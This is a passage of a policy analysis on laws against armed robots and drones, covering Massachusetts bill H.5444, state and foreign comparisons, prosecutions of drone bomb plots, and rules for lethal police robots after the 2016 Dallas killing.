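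The exemption for recreational drones requires the operator to comply with all federal rules, as the New York State Senate's *Applicability and restrictions* (2026) shows. A hobbyist who flies a gun without FAA authorization violates section 363 and so loses the exemption. Toy drones are exempt without that condition, unless the operator recklessly creates a substantial risk of injury or damage. Government employees acting in line with their duties are also exempt, so the law does little to stop police from arming drones.

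Before the law passed, Colin Ahern (2026) argued for new powers in *New York Must Lead on Drone Security*, complaining that the state's laws "remain stuck on the ground". He described a drone that dropped two knives, a phone and more than 500 grams of drugs into the yard of Marcy Correctional Facility. The smuggling was presumably already illegal, so the example better supports giving police ways to detect and stop drones than creating a new offence. The new law gives trained officers power to disable a threatening drone, within federal limits. But it covers only aircraft, so someone who sent an armed four-legged robot into the same prison would not commit the new offence.

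### An earlier case: hunting by remote control

Legislators met a similar problem in 2005, when a Texas website called Live-Shot let customers use their computers to aim and fire an ordinary rifle on a motorized mount at animals on a ranch. Hunting on the ranch was legal. Lawmakers had assumed that hunters would be standing behind the gun, so existing law barely covered remote hunting. Many states banned it within a few years.

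California's version, section 3003 of its Fish and Game Code, forbids shooting at birds or mammals with a gun or other device operated over the internet. It also forbids running a website or a shooting site for that purpose. Covering the business as well as the customer was sensible, because a customer in another state may be hard to prosecute, while the ranch and the rifle stay in California. A law on armed robots could likewise cover whoever keeps the robot, wherever its operator is.

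The reference to the internet is now too narrow. Many robots and drones take commands over a direct radio link, and some act on their own software with no connection at all. A ban that depends on the internet doesn't cover those machines, even though they have the same effect on the deer. The bills on armed robots cover remote operation by any means, which avoids this problem.

The hunting bans also don't cover a remote-controlled rifle fired at paper targets, because legislators wrote them in response to complaints about unfair hunting. Someone drafting a robot law today has to decide whether the concern is remote-controlled guns in general or only certain uses of them.

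### The charges in three real cases

All three of the best-documented American cases involve bombs, and the drone hardly mattered to the main charges.

In November 2024, FBI agents arrested Skyler Philippi in Tennessee as he prepared to attack a Nashville electricity substation with a drone. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested and Charged*, he was standing behind a vehicle with the drone switched on and the explosive device beside it, and his supposed lookouts were undercover agents. He later pleaded guilty to two charges, the attempted use of a weapon of mass destruction and the attempted destruction of an energy facility. Federal law counts an ordinary bomb as a weapon of mass destruction, and the first charge carries up to life in prison. The department's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon* refers to "what he believed to be explosives", so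 prosecutors did not need a working bomb. They also could have brought the same charges if he had planned to use a van instead of a drone.

The Arizona teenager, Marvin Jalo, was 17 when the FBI arrested him in October 2024, just before the Phoenix Pride festival. He had discussed bomb-making supplies online and had them shipped to him. A grand jury indicted him for terrorism and conspiracy to commit terrorism, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona grand jury indicts juvenile for planning attack at Phoenix Pride Festival*. He pleaded guilty to making a terroristic threat and to attempting to make one, according to ABC15's *Man pleads guilty to terroristic threats toward Phoenix Pride celebration in 2024* (2025). FOX 10 Phoenix's *Prison time for Phoenix Pride threat suspect* gives the sentence as nearly two years, with credit for time served, followed by fines and probation. This is slightly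 longer than the 18 months that H.5444 would impose just for possessing an armed robot.

Of the three, only Jason Muzzicato of Bangor, Pennsylvania, went beyond planning. He dropped explosive devices from a drone to terrorize a former girlfriend, according to the Justice Department's account in Counter-IED Report's *Pennsylvania*. Investigators found seven home-made bombs, ten guns and a DJI Phantom 3. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Northampton County Man Indicted for Illegally Possessing Guns, Homemade Bombs* describes four charges: possessing guns while under a protective order, possessing guns as an unlawful drug user, possessing an unregistered destructive device, and knowingly operating an unregistered aircraft. He pleaded guilty to all but the drug-related charge and received five years in prison.

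Section 363 was in force when prosecutors drew up those charges in 2019, but they could not use it because it is only a civil rule. The one charge about the drone concerned missing paperwork. Muzzicato went to prison because he had bombs and because a court order barred him from having guns. If a man with a clean record had registered his drone and fitted it with a lawfully bought rifle, none of the four charges would have applied. Unless he hurt or threatened someone, federal authorities could only have sought a fine under section 363 and perhaps other aviation rules, none of which would have covered a ground robot.

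### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Other countries leave a smaller gap because they control guns more strictly. The European Union's main drone rule, Regulation 2019/947, lets people fly small drones without prior permission only if the drone carries no dangerous goods and drops nothing. Ammunition and explosives would normally count as dangerous goods, so a drone with a loaded gun needs an authorization that its owner is very unlikely to get. This rule doesn't apply to ground robots, but under the EU's firearms directive, 2021/555, member states may let people own most guns only if they have good cause, such as hunting or target shooting. A hunter who mounted a rifle on a quadruped would have trouble persuading the police that he was still using it for the approved purpose.

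Britain's Firearms Act 1968 applies whether a person or a machine holds the weapon. It requires a certificate for a rifle, and the applicant must give the police a good reason for having it. The Act bans most handguns and any weapon designed or adapted to discharge a noxious liquid or gas, so a pepper-spray robot is illegal, just as a can of pepper spray is. Possessing a gun with intent to endanger life can lead to life imprisonment.

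China's 1996 gun law bans almost all private possession, so a civilian who armed a robot with a real gun would usually have committed a crime by obtaining the gun. The State Council's drone regulations, in force since January 2024, also forbid using a drone to endanger others' lives. These rules do not restrain the army, whose armed quadrupeds caused the controversy over Unitree. In 2023 the Commerce Ministry banned exporters from knowingly supplying civilian drones for military purposes, but the ban did not cover quadrupeds.

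These solutions would be hard to adopt in the United States. They rely on the state to decide who has a good enough reason to own a gun, but the US Constitution protects ownership by most adults. An American rule has to distinguish the lawful gun from the robot that carries it.

### Whether general criminal law is enough

The table below assumes an adult who may lawfully own the gun, and a state with no law on armed ground robots.

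| What the owner does | With a drone | With a ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a rifle and keeps the machine in a garage | No federal offence; a felony in Nevada and North Carolina | Usually no offence |
| Operates it on private land without firing | Federal civil penalty; a crime in several states | Usually no offence |
| Fires it at targets on private land | The same | Usually legal wherever target shooting is |
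| Sends it along a public street | The same | Depends on the state's laws on carrying guns and public order |
| Threatens or shoots someone | An ordinary crime | An ordinary crime |
| Fits a home-made bomb | A serious federal crime | A serious federal crime |

The case for leaving the law unchanged starts with the bottom two rows of the table. General offences already cover the conduct that people fear most, courts know how to apply them, and they don't become outdated when someone invents a new kind of robot. The law of attempt lets police step in before anyone is hurt, as the FBI did in Nashville. Prosecutors in the three bomb cases had plenty of charges to bring.

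Michael Day, arguing for H.5444, answers that Massachusetts should not "wait for tragedy to occur". He says in Winchester News' *Rep. Michael S. Day helps pass civil rights and technology bill* (2026) that attacks with armed drones and robots are happening "with increasing regularity". But his two examples are the Tennessee and Arizona plots. Neither involved a ground robot, and his weapons ban probably would not have helped much in either. Philippi's bomb was next to his drone when agents arrested him, so they would have had to argue that the drone was already "equipped". Reports of Jalo's case mention bomb supplies but no armed drone.

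The better argument for a new law comes from cases without a criminal plan, such as Haughwout's. If a neighbour reported a four-legged robot carrying a rifle around a back garden today, police in most states would have as much trouble naming an offence as Connecticut police had in 2015. They could ask questions, but normally could not seize the robot until its owner threatened somebody, fired dangerously or turned out to be barred from having guns. By then the owner may be able to fire the rifle from another building, and officers who disabled the robot would still have to find the person controlling it.

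An armed robot may be worse than a man with a rifle on his own porch, which is legal in much of the country, because the robot's operator takes less risk. Neighbours can see the man on the porch, and police can arrest him or shoot back. An operator who risks less may be readier to shoot, and legislators have some reason to worry about that before it happens. But no one has measured the effect among private owners, and the known videos of robots armed at home mostly show people firing at walls, woods or targets. These points support a modest offence for putting a working gun on a ground robot, perhaps with the low starting penalty of the Illinois bill. They give much less support to a long mandatory sentence, because someone who intends to kill already faces one.

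## Draft a ban on armed robots

Massachusetts legislators' first bill to ban armed robots, in 2023, would have fined violators $5,000 to $25,000. H.5444, which the state's House passed on 20 May 2026, would put violators in custody for at least 18 months. Between the two bills, California's legislature passed a ban with a much milder penalty, but the governor vetoed it.

### From a fine to a prison term

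Senator Michael Moore filed the first Massachusetts bill, S.2483, on 12 September 2023, according to the Legislature's docket. Representative Lindsay Sabadosa filed the House version. The ACLU of Massachusetts described the proposal as the first of its kind in the country. That was true of a general ban on armed robots, but several states already had laws on armed drones.

In July 2024 the Judiciary Committee merged the two bills with a third and sent the result to House Ways and Means, the committee that reviews most bills before a vote. The Massachusetts Legislature's records show no further action on it that year. Moore had also tried to use that year's economic development bill, a large package of borrowing and law changes that both chambers wanted to pass. The Legislature's list of amendments shows that the Senate adopted Moore's "Responsible Robotics" proposal. House and Senate negotiators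 dropped it from the compromise, which authorized $3.96 billion in capital spending, according to the joint summary published by Senator Brownsberger.

Moore and Sabadosa tried again in January 2025. After a hearing on 15 July, the Judiciary Committee approved Moore's S.1208 in September and a combined House bill in October. House Ways and Means filed its own version, H.5444, on 19 May 2026, and the House suspended its rules and passed it the next day, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). A member proposed one amendment, on drones, and withdrew it. John Gaskey, a Republican and the only member to vote no, did not speak on the bill, according to the Athol Daily News. The vote of 155 to 1 shows that the idea of a ban is popular, but it is weaker evidence that members had considered the prison terms, because they had the final text for one day and nobody argued against it on the floor.

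### What the Senate has done since

H.5444 went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee on 21 May. The Massachusetts Legislature's page for the bill still showed it there on 16 July, and LegiScan lists no later action. The Senate again used the economic development bill instead. Debate on the 2026 package opened on 22 July, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2026), and the Senate passed it the next day with a robot ban, Amendment 118. The press release reproduced in the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026) also mentions an Amendment 595, so senators had hundreds of other amendments to consider in those two days.

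The press release describes Amendment 118 as a ban on possessing, operating, making or selling armed robots, punishable by up to five years in prison. It mentions no minimum sentence, and the only waivers it lists are for defence companies. A press release can leave such details out, so this doesn't show that the Senate rejected the House's 18-month minimum. The negotiators should compare the two texts on that point.

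The housing group CHAPA (2026) reported that six legislators must reconcile the two chambers' packages. They include Aaron Michlewitz, who signed the committee report recommending H.5444, and Michael Rodrigues, who chairs the Senate committee that received it. The ban has a better chance than in 2024, when the House had not passed its own. But the negotiators must also settle disputes about housing and hundreds of millions of dollars in borrowing, and they could drop a robot ban with little political damage.

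New rules for this session let both chambers vote on a compromise after the usual deadline of 31 July, according to Banker & Tradesman. Lisinski (2026), in *Lower your expectations*, reported that 13 bills were still in negotiation on 17 November and that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, did not expect legislators to finish all of them. Any bill that has not reached Governor Maura Healey when the term ends on 5 January 2027 will expire. Neither chamber held a roll-call vote in the week of 23 November, according to Katzen (2026), in *Beacon Hill Roll Call*. As far as the public record shows, the ban had not become law by early December. The Senate could still pass H.5444 separately in an informal session, but a single objection can stop a bill there.

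### The prison terms in H.5444

| Offence | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Armed robot, first offence | 18 months in a house of correction, or 2½ years in state prison | 2½ years in a house of correction, or 5 years in state prison |
| Armed robot, second offence | 5 years | 7 years |
| Armed robot, third offence | 7 years | 10 years |
| Armed robot, fourth or later offence | 10 years | 15 years |
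| Threatening, harassing or restraining someone with a robot, first offence | None; a fine alone is possible | 2½ years and $1,000 |
| The same, repeated | None; a fine alone is possible | 10 years and $15,000 |

A house of correction is a county jail for shorter sentences. For a first offence, the judge can choose between it and state prison but cannot suspend the sentence or go below 18 months. The offender cannot get parole, work release or time off for good conduct until those 18 months are over. H.5444 also forbids courts to "continue without a finding", a common Massachusetts practice in which the judge puts a case on hold and dismisses it if the defendant stays out of trouble. This leaves most of the discretion to the prosecutor, who can decline to charge a harmless offender or use the threat of 18 months to obtain a guilty plea to another charge.

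The drafters appear to have copied these terms from section 10 of the same chapter of state law, which punishes people who carry a gun without a licence. The minimum, the ban on parole and the steps for repeat offenders are almost identical. But section 10 generally does not apply to people in their own home or workplace. H.5444 makes no exception for the home and offers no licence, only waivers for a few purposes. Someone who keeps an armed robot in a garage would therefore face a heavier penalty than someone who keeps an unlicensed gun there, because state law sets no such minimum for the gun.

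The separate offence of using a robot to threaten, harass or restrain someone covers unarmed robots too. It adds little for harassment, which Massachusetts already punishes with up to two and a half years in jail, but it makes clear that a harasser who uses a robot is still liable.

The penalties for the two offences don't match the danger. A man who uses an unarmed robot dog to terrorize a former girlfriend could get only a fine, while his neighbour, who mounts a pepper-ball launcher on a robot and never takes it out of the shed, must serve 18 months. A drafter should make the penalty depend mainly on the danger. Fitting a weapon to a robot could be a misdemeanor with a fine and a short maximum jail term. Sending a robot with a loaded gun among people could carry several years in prison, and doing so to injure or terrify someone could carry more. Judges would then not have to punish someone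 who keeps an armed robot in a shed as if he were preparing an attack.

H.5444 doesn't specify what happens to the robot either. A court might be able to confiscate it under general rules, but a quadruped can cost $100,000 and may belong to an employer who didn't know about the gun. It would be fairer to confiscate the weapon in every case and the robot only if its owner took part in the offence.

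### Private lawsuits

Under H.5444, any individual may sue for damages from a violation or ask a court to order that it stop. Someone who wins is also entitled to reasonable lawyers' fees. These provisions matter most to people who were frightened but lost little money. A tenant whose neighbour patrols the hallway with an armed robot could ask a judge to have the weapon removed, without waiting for a prosecutor to act.

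The word "individual" probably excludes companies and public bodies. Under this clause, a parent could sue over an armed robot on school grounds, but the school district could not. Boston Dynamics could not use the clause against a customer who had armed a Spot, although it could still sue for breach of contract. Replacing "individual" with "person", which in law normally includes organizations, would let them sue.

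The clause sets no minimum award, so a plaintiff has to prove a real loss to get money. That discourages people from suing harmless hobbyists for profit. But a plaintiff who loses normally doesn't pay the defendant's lawyer, so a club that builds fighting robots could spend thousands of dollars defeating a weak claim. Letting judges award fees against a plaintiff who sued in bad faith would reduce that risk without deterring people who have reason to be afraid.

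### Exemptions, and who is missing

H.5444 exempts the US Department of Defense and the Massachusetts National Guard completely. A "defense industrial company" is exempt for robots within the scope of its contract with the department. A separate clause covers state and local police, mainly for bomb disposal and certain emergencies.

The list does not include federal police such as the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, because the bill takes its definition of a law enforcement agency from a state law on Massachusetts police. It also leaves out the Coast Guard, which normally belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. Bomb squads that come from New Hampshire to help are not included either.

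Federal agents would rarely go to prison because of this omission. Under the US Constitution, a state generally cannot punish federal officers for doing what federal law authorizes and their duties reasonably require. Their suppliers have less protection. A Massachusetts company that built an armed robot for the FBI would need a waiver from the state attorney general, because it would have no contract with the Department of Defense. Legislators who want to leave federal policing to federal law should explicitly exempt federal agencies and their contractors. If they want the state to regulate immigration officers' armed robots, they should say so explicitly in the law and expect a court case.

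Defence start-ups have a similar difficulty. A company usually builds a prototype to win a contract, so it has no contract while it is building. A subcontractor may have a contract only with a larger company. Both would need waivers to be safe. The bill does not define "defense industrial company", and it does not require such a company to have a particular purpose to get a waiver, as it does every other applicant. As the bill is worded, the attorney general could allow a company to make armed robots for a foreign army or a private security firm. The economic development package that contains the Senate's ban also sets aside $100 million for the defence sector, so legislators have an interest in being generous to defence companies. A drafter could limit these waivers to work intended for the US armed forces.

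The exemptions are also broader than necessary. H.5444 excludes these bodies and robots from the entire section, including the ban on threats and the right to sue. If a contractor's test robot injured a passer-by, the victim could still sue for negligence but not under this law, which provides for lawyers' fees. Exempting contractors only from the weapons ban would let them do their work and preserve the victim's rights under the law.

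### Waivers for testing, teaching and entertainment

The attorney general may also grant waivers for three other purposes. The first is developing or testing technology to detect, prevent or reduce the unauthorized arming of robots. A manufacturer testing whether its robot can recognize a gun mounted on its back would have to mount one, which would otherwise be a crime. Moore's summary of S.1208, on the Massachusetts Legislature's website, mentions only this purpose and the exemption for defence work. H.5444 adds education and entertainment, which could cover a university course, a film or a contest between fighting robots.

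Each waiver must be "solely" for its purpose. A researcher who burns weeds with a robot, as the group at Texas A&M did, could perhaps call the work educational, but a farmer who buys the finished machine could not. If a court counted the torch as a weapon, the farmer would have no waiver to apply for. A fourth waiver category, for agriculture and other civilian work, would solve this.

The bill sets no criteria, deadline, fee or right of appeal for waivers, and leaves the attorney general to write the regulations. That makes sense for technical details, but an applicant who starts before getting an answer risks prison. A 60-day deadline, with written reasons for a refusal, would help. A public list of waivers, with trade secrets removed, would also let residents check who is allowed to arm robots near them. The attorney general should also be able to give a contest organizer one waiver that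 covers all competitors, including during the months when their robots are at home.

H.5444 has no starting date, so under Massachusetts law it would normally take effect 90 days after it passes, or at once if legislators declare an emergency. The attorney general's rules on waivers could easily take longer. Owners of previously legal armed robots would then be committing a crime before they could apply for a waiver. A transitional clause could read: "This section takes effect six months after the attorney general publishes rules on waivers. A person who removes the weapon before then does not commit an offence."

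### What California, New York and Montana did differently

California's AB 2681 would have made arming a robot an infraction, punishable by a fine but not jail, with no exemption for police. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024, according to Mintz. Newsom said it would have blocked potentially beneficial police uses of robots, including some uses of force. He did not object to a ban on civilians. Unanimous votes are more than enough to override a veto, but California legislators have not overridden a governor in more than four decades. The narrower SB 93 followed in 2025 and also failed.

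An infraction also gives officers little power to search a house or take a weapon away, and they normally respond to one with a ticket. Police who learned of a quadruped robot with a loaded rifle would need some other law to deal with it. H.5444 solves that problem, but a misdemeanor would too, without an 18-month minimum.

New York's bill would impose a civil penalty, so an offender would not get a criminal record. It exempts police and the armed forces, whereas Montana's bill would have covered local police as well as private people. Albert Fox Cahn, who directs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, called New York's bill an "important step" in an interview with Popular Science but wanted more done about police robots. He feared that departments would turn them into "lethal long arms of the law".

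Drafters therefore have to decide whether to cover police and civilians in one bill. A single ban is simpler and holds a city to the same rules as its residents. But California's proposed ban on civilians arming robots failed because of a dispute about police. The Massachusetts bill avoided that, at least in the House, by giving police limited permissions. Two bills would be safer where the governor or the police unions are hostile, because the civilian ban could pass even if the police bill stalled. Legislators who have already passed a popular civilian ban may then lose interest in the police bill, which is harder to pass.

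### A hobbyist with a can of pepper spray

Suppose an adult hobbyist in Massachusetts straps a canister of pepper spray to a robot dog at home to see whether the robot can work the nozzle. The hobbyist threatens nobody and sprays only a garden wall. Adults in the state can buy pepper spray without a licence, and the robot is legal too.

| Text | Consequence for the hobbyist |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts, S.2483 of 2023 | Probably a fine of $5,000 to $25,000 |
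| Massachusetts, H.5444 | At least 18 months in custody, at most 5 years |
| Massachusetts, Senate Amendment 118 | Probably covered; up to 5 years |
| California, AB 2681 | An infraction: a fine, no jail |
| California, SB 93 | Nothing for fitting the canister; probably an offence once the robot operates |
| New York, Responsible Robotics Act | A civil penalty |
| Illinois, SB3930 | Nothing, because it covers only drones |

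The hobbyist has almost no defence under H.5444, because irritants count as weapons and the hobbyist knew what was in the canister. They might have obtained a waiver for education or entertainment if they had applied before the experiment. The judge has to impose 18 months, even if the case seems absurd. If the hobbyist repeats the experiment after release, the minimum is five years.

Few prosecutors would bring this case, and some juries would refuse to convict. Supporters could reasonably add that police must be able to act before someone with worse intentions uses the same machine. But a law that works only if prosecutors ignore it in easy cases gives them too much power over people they dislike. California's and New York's penalties are closer to what the hobbyist deserves. Montana's bill would also apply to the hobbyist if it counts pepper spray as a weapon.

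To fix this, the drafter could let a first offender who hasn't hurt or threatened anyone hand over the pepper spray canister and pay a fine. The full penalties would apply to guns and explosives, to spraying near other people, and to repeat offenders. Exempting pepper spray entirely would be a poor fix, because a robot that sprays a crowd can cause panic and injuries.

### The case for a ban

One of the main arguments supporters have made for the Massachusetts bill is the civil-liberties argument that people should not have to fear armed machines, whoever controls them. When the House voted, Michael Day, the Judiciary Committee's House chair, stressed possession, describing the bill as a ban on having "drones and robots equipped to harm others" (Ron Mariano, *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills*, 2026).

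Robot makers support a ban with the same argument about public trust that they made for their 2022 pledge. Three of their representatives testified for S.1208 in July 2025: Tom Ryden of MassRobotics, a robotics innovation centre in Boston; Kelly Peterson of Boston Dynamics; and Grant Baker of the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), a trade group (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*). Residents who worry about armed robots may well object to unarmed ones too, although Unitree's growing sales suggest that many buyers are not put off.

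Neither group's support should automatically count as support for H.5444. The ACLU of Massachusetts published its arguments in 2023 and 2024, when the bill proposed fines, and its parent organization has long opposed mandatory minimum sentences. Boston Dynamics and the others testified ten months before the House published its final text. Legislators who cite these groups should ask whether they also support the 18-month sentence.

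### The objections

Supporters of the mandatory minimum can argue that it sends a clear message and treats offenders equally. Massachusetts already uses the same minimum for carrying unlicensed guns, and an armed robot might be more dangerous than a person with a pistol. But criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Arming a robot is also a rare crime whose offenders range from pranksters to would-be killers, and judges need discretion to sentence them differently. The case for a minimum would be stronger if courts had been too lenient with such offenders, but there are no cases yet to show that.

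Gun owners could object that a ban infringes the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. Since 2022 the US Supreme Court has required governments to show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition of regulation. Even the owner of a pepper-spray robot might have an argument, because courts have applied the amendment to stun guns. In 2016 the Supreme Court set aside a ruling that had upheld Massachusetts's ban on them, and in 2018 the state's highest court struck the ban down.

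The state can reasonably answer that H.5444 takes away nobody's rifle and forbids only one way of mounting it. It can also cite a 1771 New Jersey law against setting loaded guns to fire when someone touched a string. The objection to those trap guns was much the same as the objection to armed robots, that they could shoot someone with nobody standing behind them. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a modern law does not need an exact historical twin, so a court would probably uphold a ban on robots with guns. It could be more sceptical of a ban that punishes a disabled owner for using a robot to hold pepper spray in self-defence at home. An exception for less dangerous weapons used in self-defence at home would make the law easier to defend in court, but it would also let people buy machines that could be used elsewhere.

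The burden on research is easier to reduce. MassRobotics, which works with many young robotics companies, supported the 2025 bill, which suggests that most of them don't expect trouble. But most of them don't arm robots. The ban would affect university groups without a military contract, companies testing safeguards and inventors whose tools a prosecutor might call weapons. Waiting a year for a waiver could end their projects, and scientists can hardly be expected to risk prison over an unclear definition. The law could instead give standing permission to laboratories that register with the attorney general, keep the robot in a closed area and record each test. This would protect the public just as well as individual waivers would.

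A final objection is that the industry helped to write its own rules. A Boston Dynamics representative told The Robot Report in 2023 that the company was proud to have helped "develop" the bill with its sponsors and civil-rights advocates. The company and the ACLU of Massachusetts announced the bill in nearly the same words. Both promised, in Boston Dynamics' wording, "common-sense regulations" that would protect the public and bring stability to "an emerging market".

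Companies often know best how their machines work, and the ACLU's involvement makes it less likely that the bill is merely a favour to one of them. The ban would also bind Boston Dynamics. But it would change very little for the company, which doesn't sell armed robots and would gain a waiver under which it could test safeguards. H.5444 places no duties on companies that sell unarmed robots. They would not have to check buyers, keep sales records, report a customer who has armed a robot or build in any protection. The bill punishes only people who arm a robot, or who sell or keep an armed one.

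That may be the right choice, since tracking every buyer of a cheap robot dog would be expensive and would invade the privacy of many harmless customers. But legislators should make it deliberately, after hearing from people who were not consulted when the bill was first drafted, such as defence lawyers, hobbyists and farmers. The bill could include a more modest requirement that manufacturers tell the attorney general when they learn that someone in the state has armed one of their robots. Boston Dynamics already claims the right to act on such information under its leases, so it would have little reason to call this requirement unreasonable.

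## Set rules for police robots that could kill

If H.5444 becomes law, Massachusetts police will be allowed to use an armed robot against a suspected bomb but not against a person. Dallas police had no rule allowing or banning the use of a robot to kill when, on 8 July 2016, they killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-squad robot. It is still the only confirmed killing by an American police robot, so both supporters and opponents of armed police robots cite it.

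### Dallas, July 2016

On the evening of 7 July, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot at officers guarding a rally against police shootings of Black men. He killed four Dallas police officers and a transit officer, then took cover in a community college. A 44-foot (13 m) hallway separated him from the police negotiators, and investigators later collected 118 shell casings there, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. The standoff lasted into the next morning, when police sent in the robot with a pound of explosive and detonated the explosive near him.

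David Brown, the police chief, said that negotiations had failed and that other options "would have exposed our officers to grave danger", according to Halcli and Frazee's *Robot delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first*. He asked the officers how much explosive they were using and told them not to bring the building down, which he said "was the extent of my guidance", according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb*. Two students were hiding in the building during the standoff, too afraid to come out.

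A written procedure might have made someone responsible for checking who else was inside. The department had owned the robot since 2008, but when Gawker asked for its plans for using it this way and any doctrine on that model, the department had no such records, according to Gawker's *The Dallas Police Department Was Completely Winging It*.

On 31 January 2018 prosecutors announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers. Grand juries there examine every police shooting, and this one had to decide whether the force was "reasonable given the unique facts and circumstances", according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *No charges for Dallas officers who killed sniper during rally* (2018). The jurors did not have to find that using the robot was a last resort, and their decision set no precedent for other police forces. Johnson's family had no lawsuit pending in federal court, so no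 judge was about to examine the case either.

The department refused to give the Associated Press the transcripts of the negotiations, citing the continuing investigation. Outsiders therefore could not check Brown's claim that talking had failed. A rule could require police to release such records once prosecutors have closed the case.

### Oakland and San Francisco, 2022

A 2021 California law requires police departments to get their city council's approval for a policy on military-style equipment, including ground robots. Oakland and San Francisco therefore both faced the question of whether to let police use robots to kill in the same autumn.

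In Oakland, the discussion included robots armed with shotguns. The Intercept reported this on 17 October 2022, and the next day the police department announced on Facebook that it would not arm robots, according to The Western Journal's *Police Robots Authorized to Kill?*. The quick retreat shows how unpopular the idea was, but the department could reverse its decision just as easily.

San Francisco's dispute began with a sentence that Supervisor Aaron Peskin had added to the draft policy: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person". The police struck it out, according to AlterNet's *San Francisco Police Department wants to use robots to kill criminal suspects* (2022). Their version, quoted by EFF (2022), let officers use robots in arrests, "critical incidents", emergencies and searches under a warrant. It allowed deadly force only when the risk of death was "imminent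 and outweighs any other force option available to SFPD".

EFF objected that police could bring an armed robot to every arrest and perhaps, depending on what "critical" meant, to a protest. The text supports this reading, because it limited when a robot could kill but not when it could carry a weapon. The test for killing was also badly drafted, because a risk can't be weighed against a "force option". The drafters presumably meant that officers must have no less dangerous way to stop the threat.

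The supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022 (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*), after adding two limits. Officers first had to try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work, and only a few high-ranking officers could authorize the use of a robot for deadly force.

San Francisco's supervisors vote on such measures twice, and the second vote is usually a formality. This time, after a week of protests, they reversed their decision. On 6 December they banned deadly force by robots and sent the question back to a committee. They had learned little new about the robots in that week, so the reversal is better evidence of public opposition than of a flaw in the policy. In June 2026, EFF cited the ban as an example of a rule that is too weak, because it covers only deadly force. Police could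 still use pepper spray or rubber bullets from a robot without breaking it.

### New York City's two bills

New York City's first bill on the subject, Int. 2240, followed viral videos of a police robot dog in the Bronx. Its sponsor, Ben Kallos, called it the "No Killer Robots Act". The amended text was fifteen lines long (Wood, 2021, *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*). The bill would have stopped the police department from authorizing the use of an armed robot, or the use of any robot in a way "substantially likely to cause death or serious physical injury".

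The second ban covered a gap in the first. The bill defined a weapon as a device "designed to inflict death or serious physical injury", and a police lawyer could argue that an explosive designed to break down walls doesn't meet that definition. Under the second ban, the explosive's purpose would not matter if police detonated it beside a person. But both bans applied only to what the department authorized, so an officer who armed a robot without authorization might not have caused a violation. Wording such as "The department and its officers shall not use or authorize" would have covered officers acting on their own as well as the department's decisions.

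The bill also did not ban weapons meant to cause pain or minor injury. A state bill with nearly the same wording counts devices designed to cause "nonlethal injury" as weapons and covers every police agency in the state. A member of the State Assembly reintroduced the state bill in March 2025, according to the New York State Senate website.

The city council never passed Int. 2240, which lapsed at the end of 2021. Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced a successor on 30 April 2026, and it went to the Committee on Public Safety, according to New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026). The new bill improves on Int. 2240 by covering uses likely to cause any physical injury, serious or not. But it leaves out drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. Int. 2240 defined a robot broadly enough to include them.

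The police department already forbids arming its robots. Eleni Manis, research director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told CBS News that the bill would make this policy permanent. The bill would change little now, but it would prevent a future police commissioner from dropping the policy without asking the council.

### The case for permission

Supporters of lethal police robots usually describe a mass shooting in which the gunman is about to kill again, officers who approach him will probably be shot, and nothing else will stop him in time. Many add that they have no current plans to use such a robot, according to Policing Project's *Force*.

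If all of this is true, American law probably supports their position. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Was using the Dallas robot bomb legal?* argues that when police may legally kill someone to prevent an imminent death, they may use a robot with a bomb just as they may use a rifle. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), agreed about the law, although he opposes armed police robots. A commentator for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of new technology, also wanted the same standard for force used in person and remotely, and thought that Dallas had met it. The dispute is mostly about whether the supporters' assumptions hold in practice and whether police will use armed robots only in such rare cases.

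#### Is the danger imminent?

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, pointed out that courts usually ask whether there was an immediate threat to the officer or others. In Stanford CIS's *Use of police robot to kill Dallas shooting suspect*, she said it is unclear how to apply that test "if the threat is to a robot – and the police may be far away". A suspect who shoots at a robot destroys equipment, and police can wait if the nearest officer is behind a wall and everyone else has left.

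Joh's objection is weaker when hostages or bystanders are in danger, because keeping officers safe does not protect them. Dallas was an intermediate case. Johnson had just killed five people and officers were close to him, but police had contained him in one part of the building for hours. Judging the decision requires knowing whether the officers could have moved back without letting him reach anyone else.

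In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that judges must consider the whole encounter, not only the moment when the officer felt threatened. A judge could therefore consider why police ended a standoff when they did. A city can go further than the Constitution requires by adopting a rule that danger to a robot, or to officers who can safely withdraw, does not justify deadly force.

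#### Is there no other way?

A robot that can carry a bomb to a suspect can often carry something else, such as a telephone or a camera. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, reports that Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker in 2016, the year of the Dallas killing. The same approach might not have worked on Johnson, who was shooting at anyone he could see, but the case shows why, before sending an armed robot, a commander should have to record what an unarmed one could do.

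#### Does distance make officers calmer or quicker to kill?

The strongest argument for allowing police robots to kill is that it spares officers' lives, and few opponents deny this. It may also protect suspects, since an officer who is not afraid can take more time. But the Policing Project worries that a person on a screen is easier to shoot, which is just as plausible. Neither side has good evidence from police robots, because there has been only one killing in ten years, and the Policing Project itself asks for more research.

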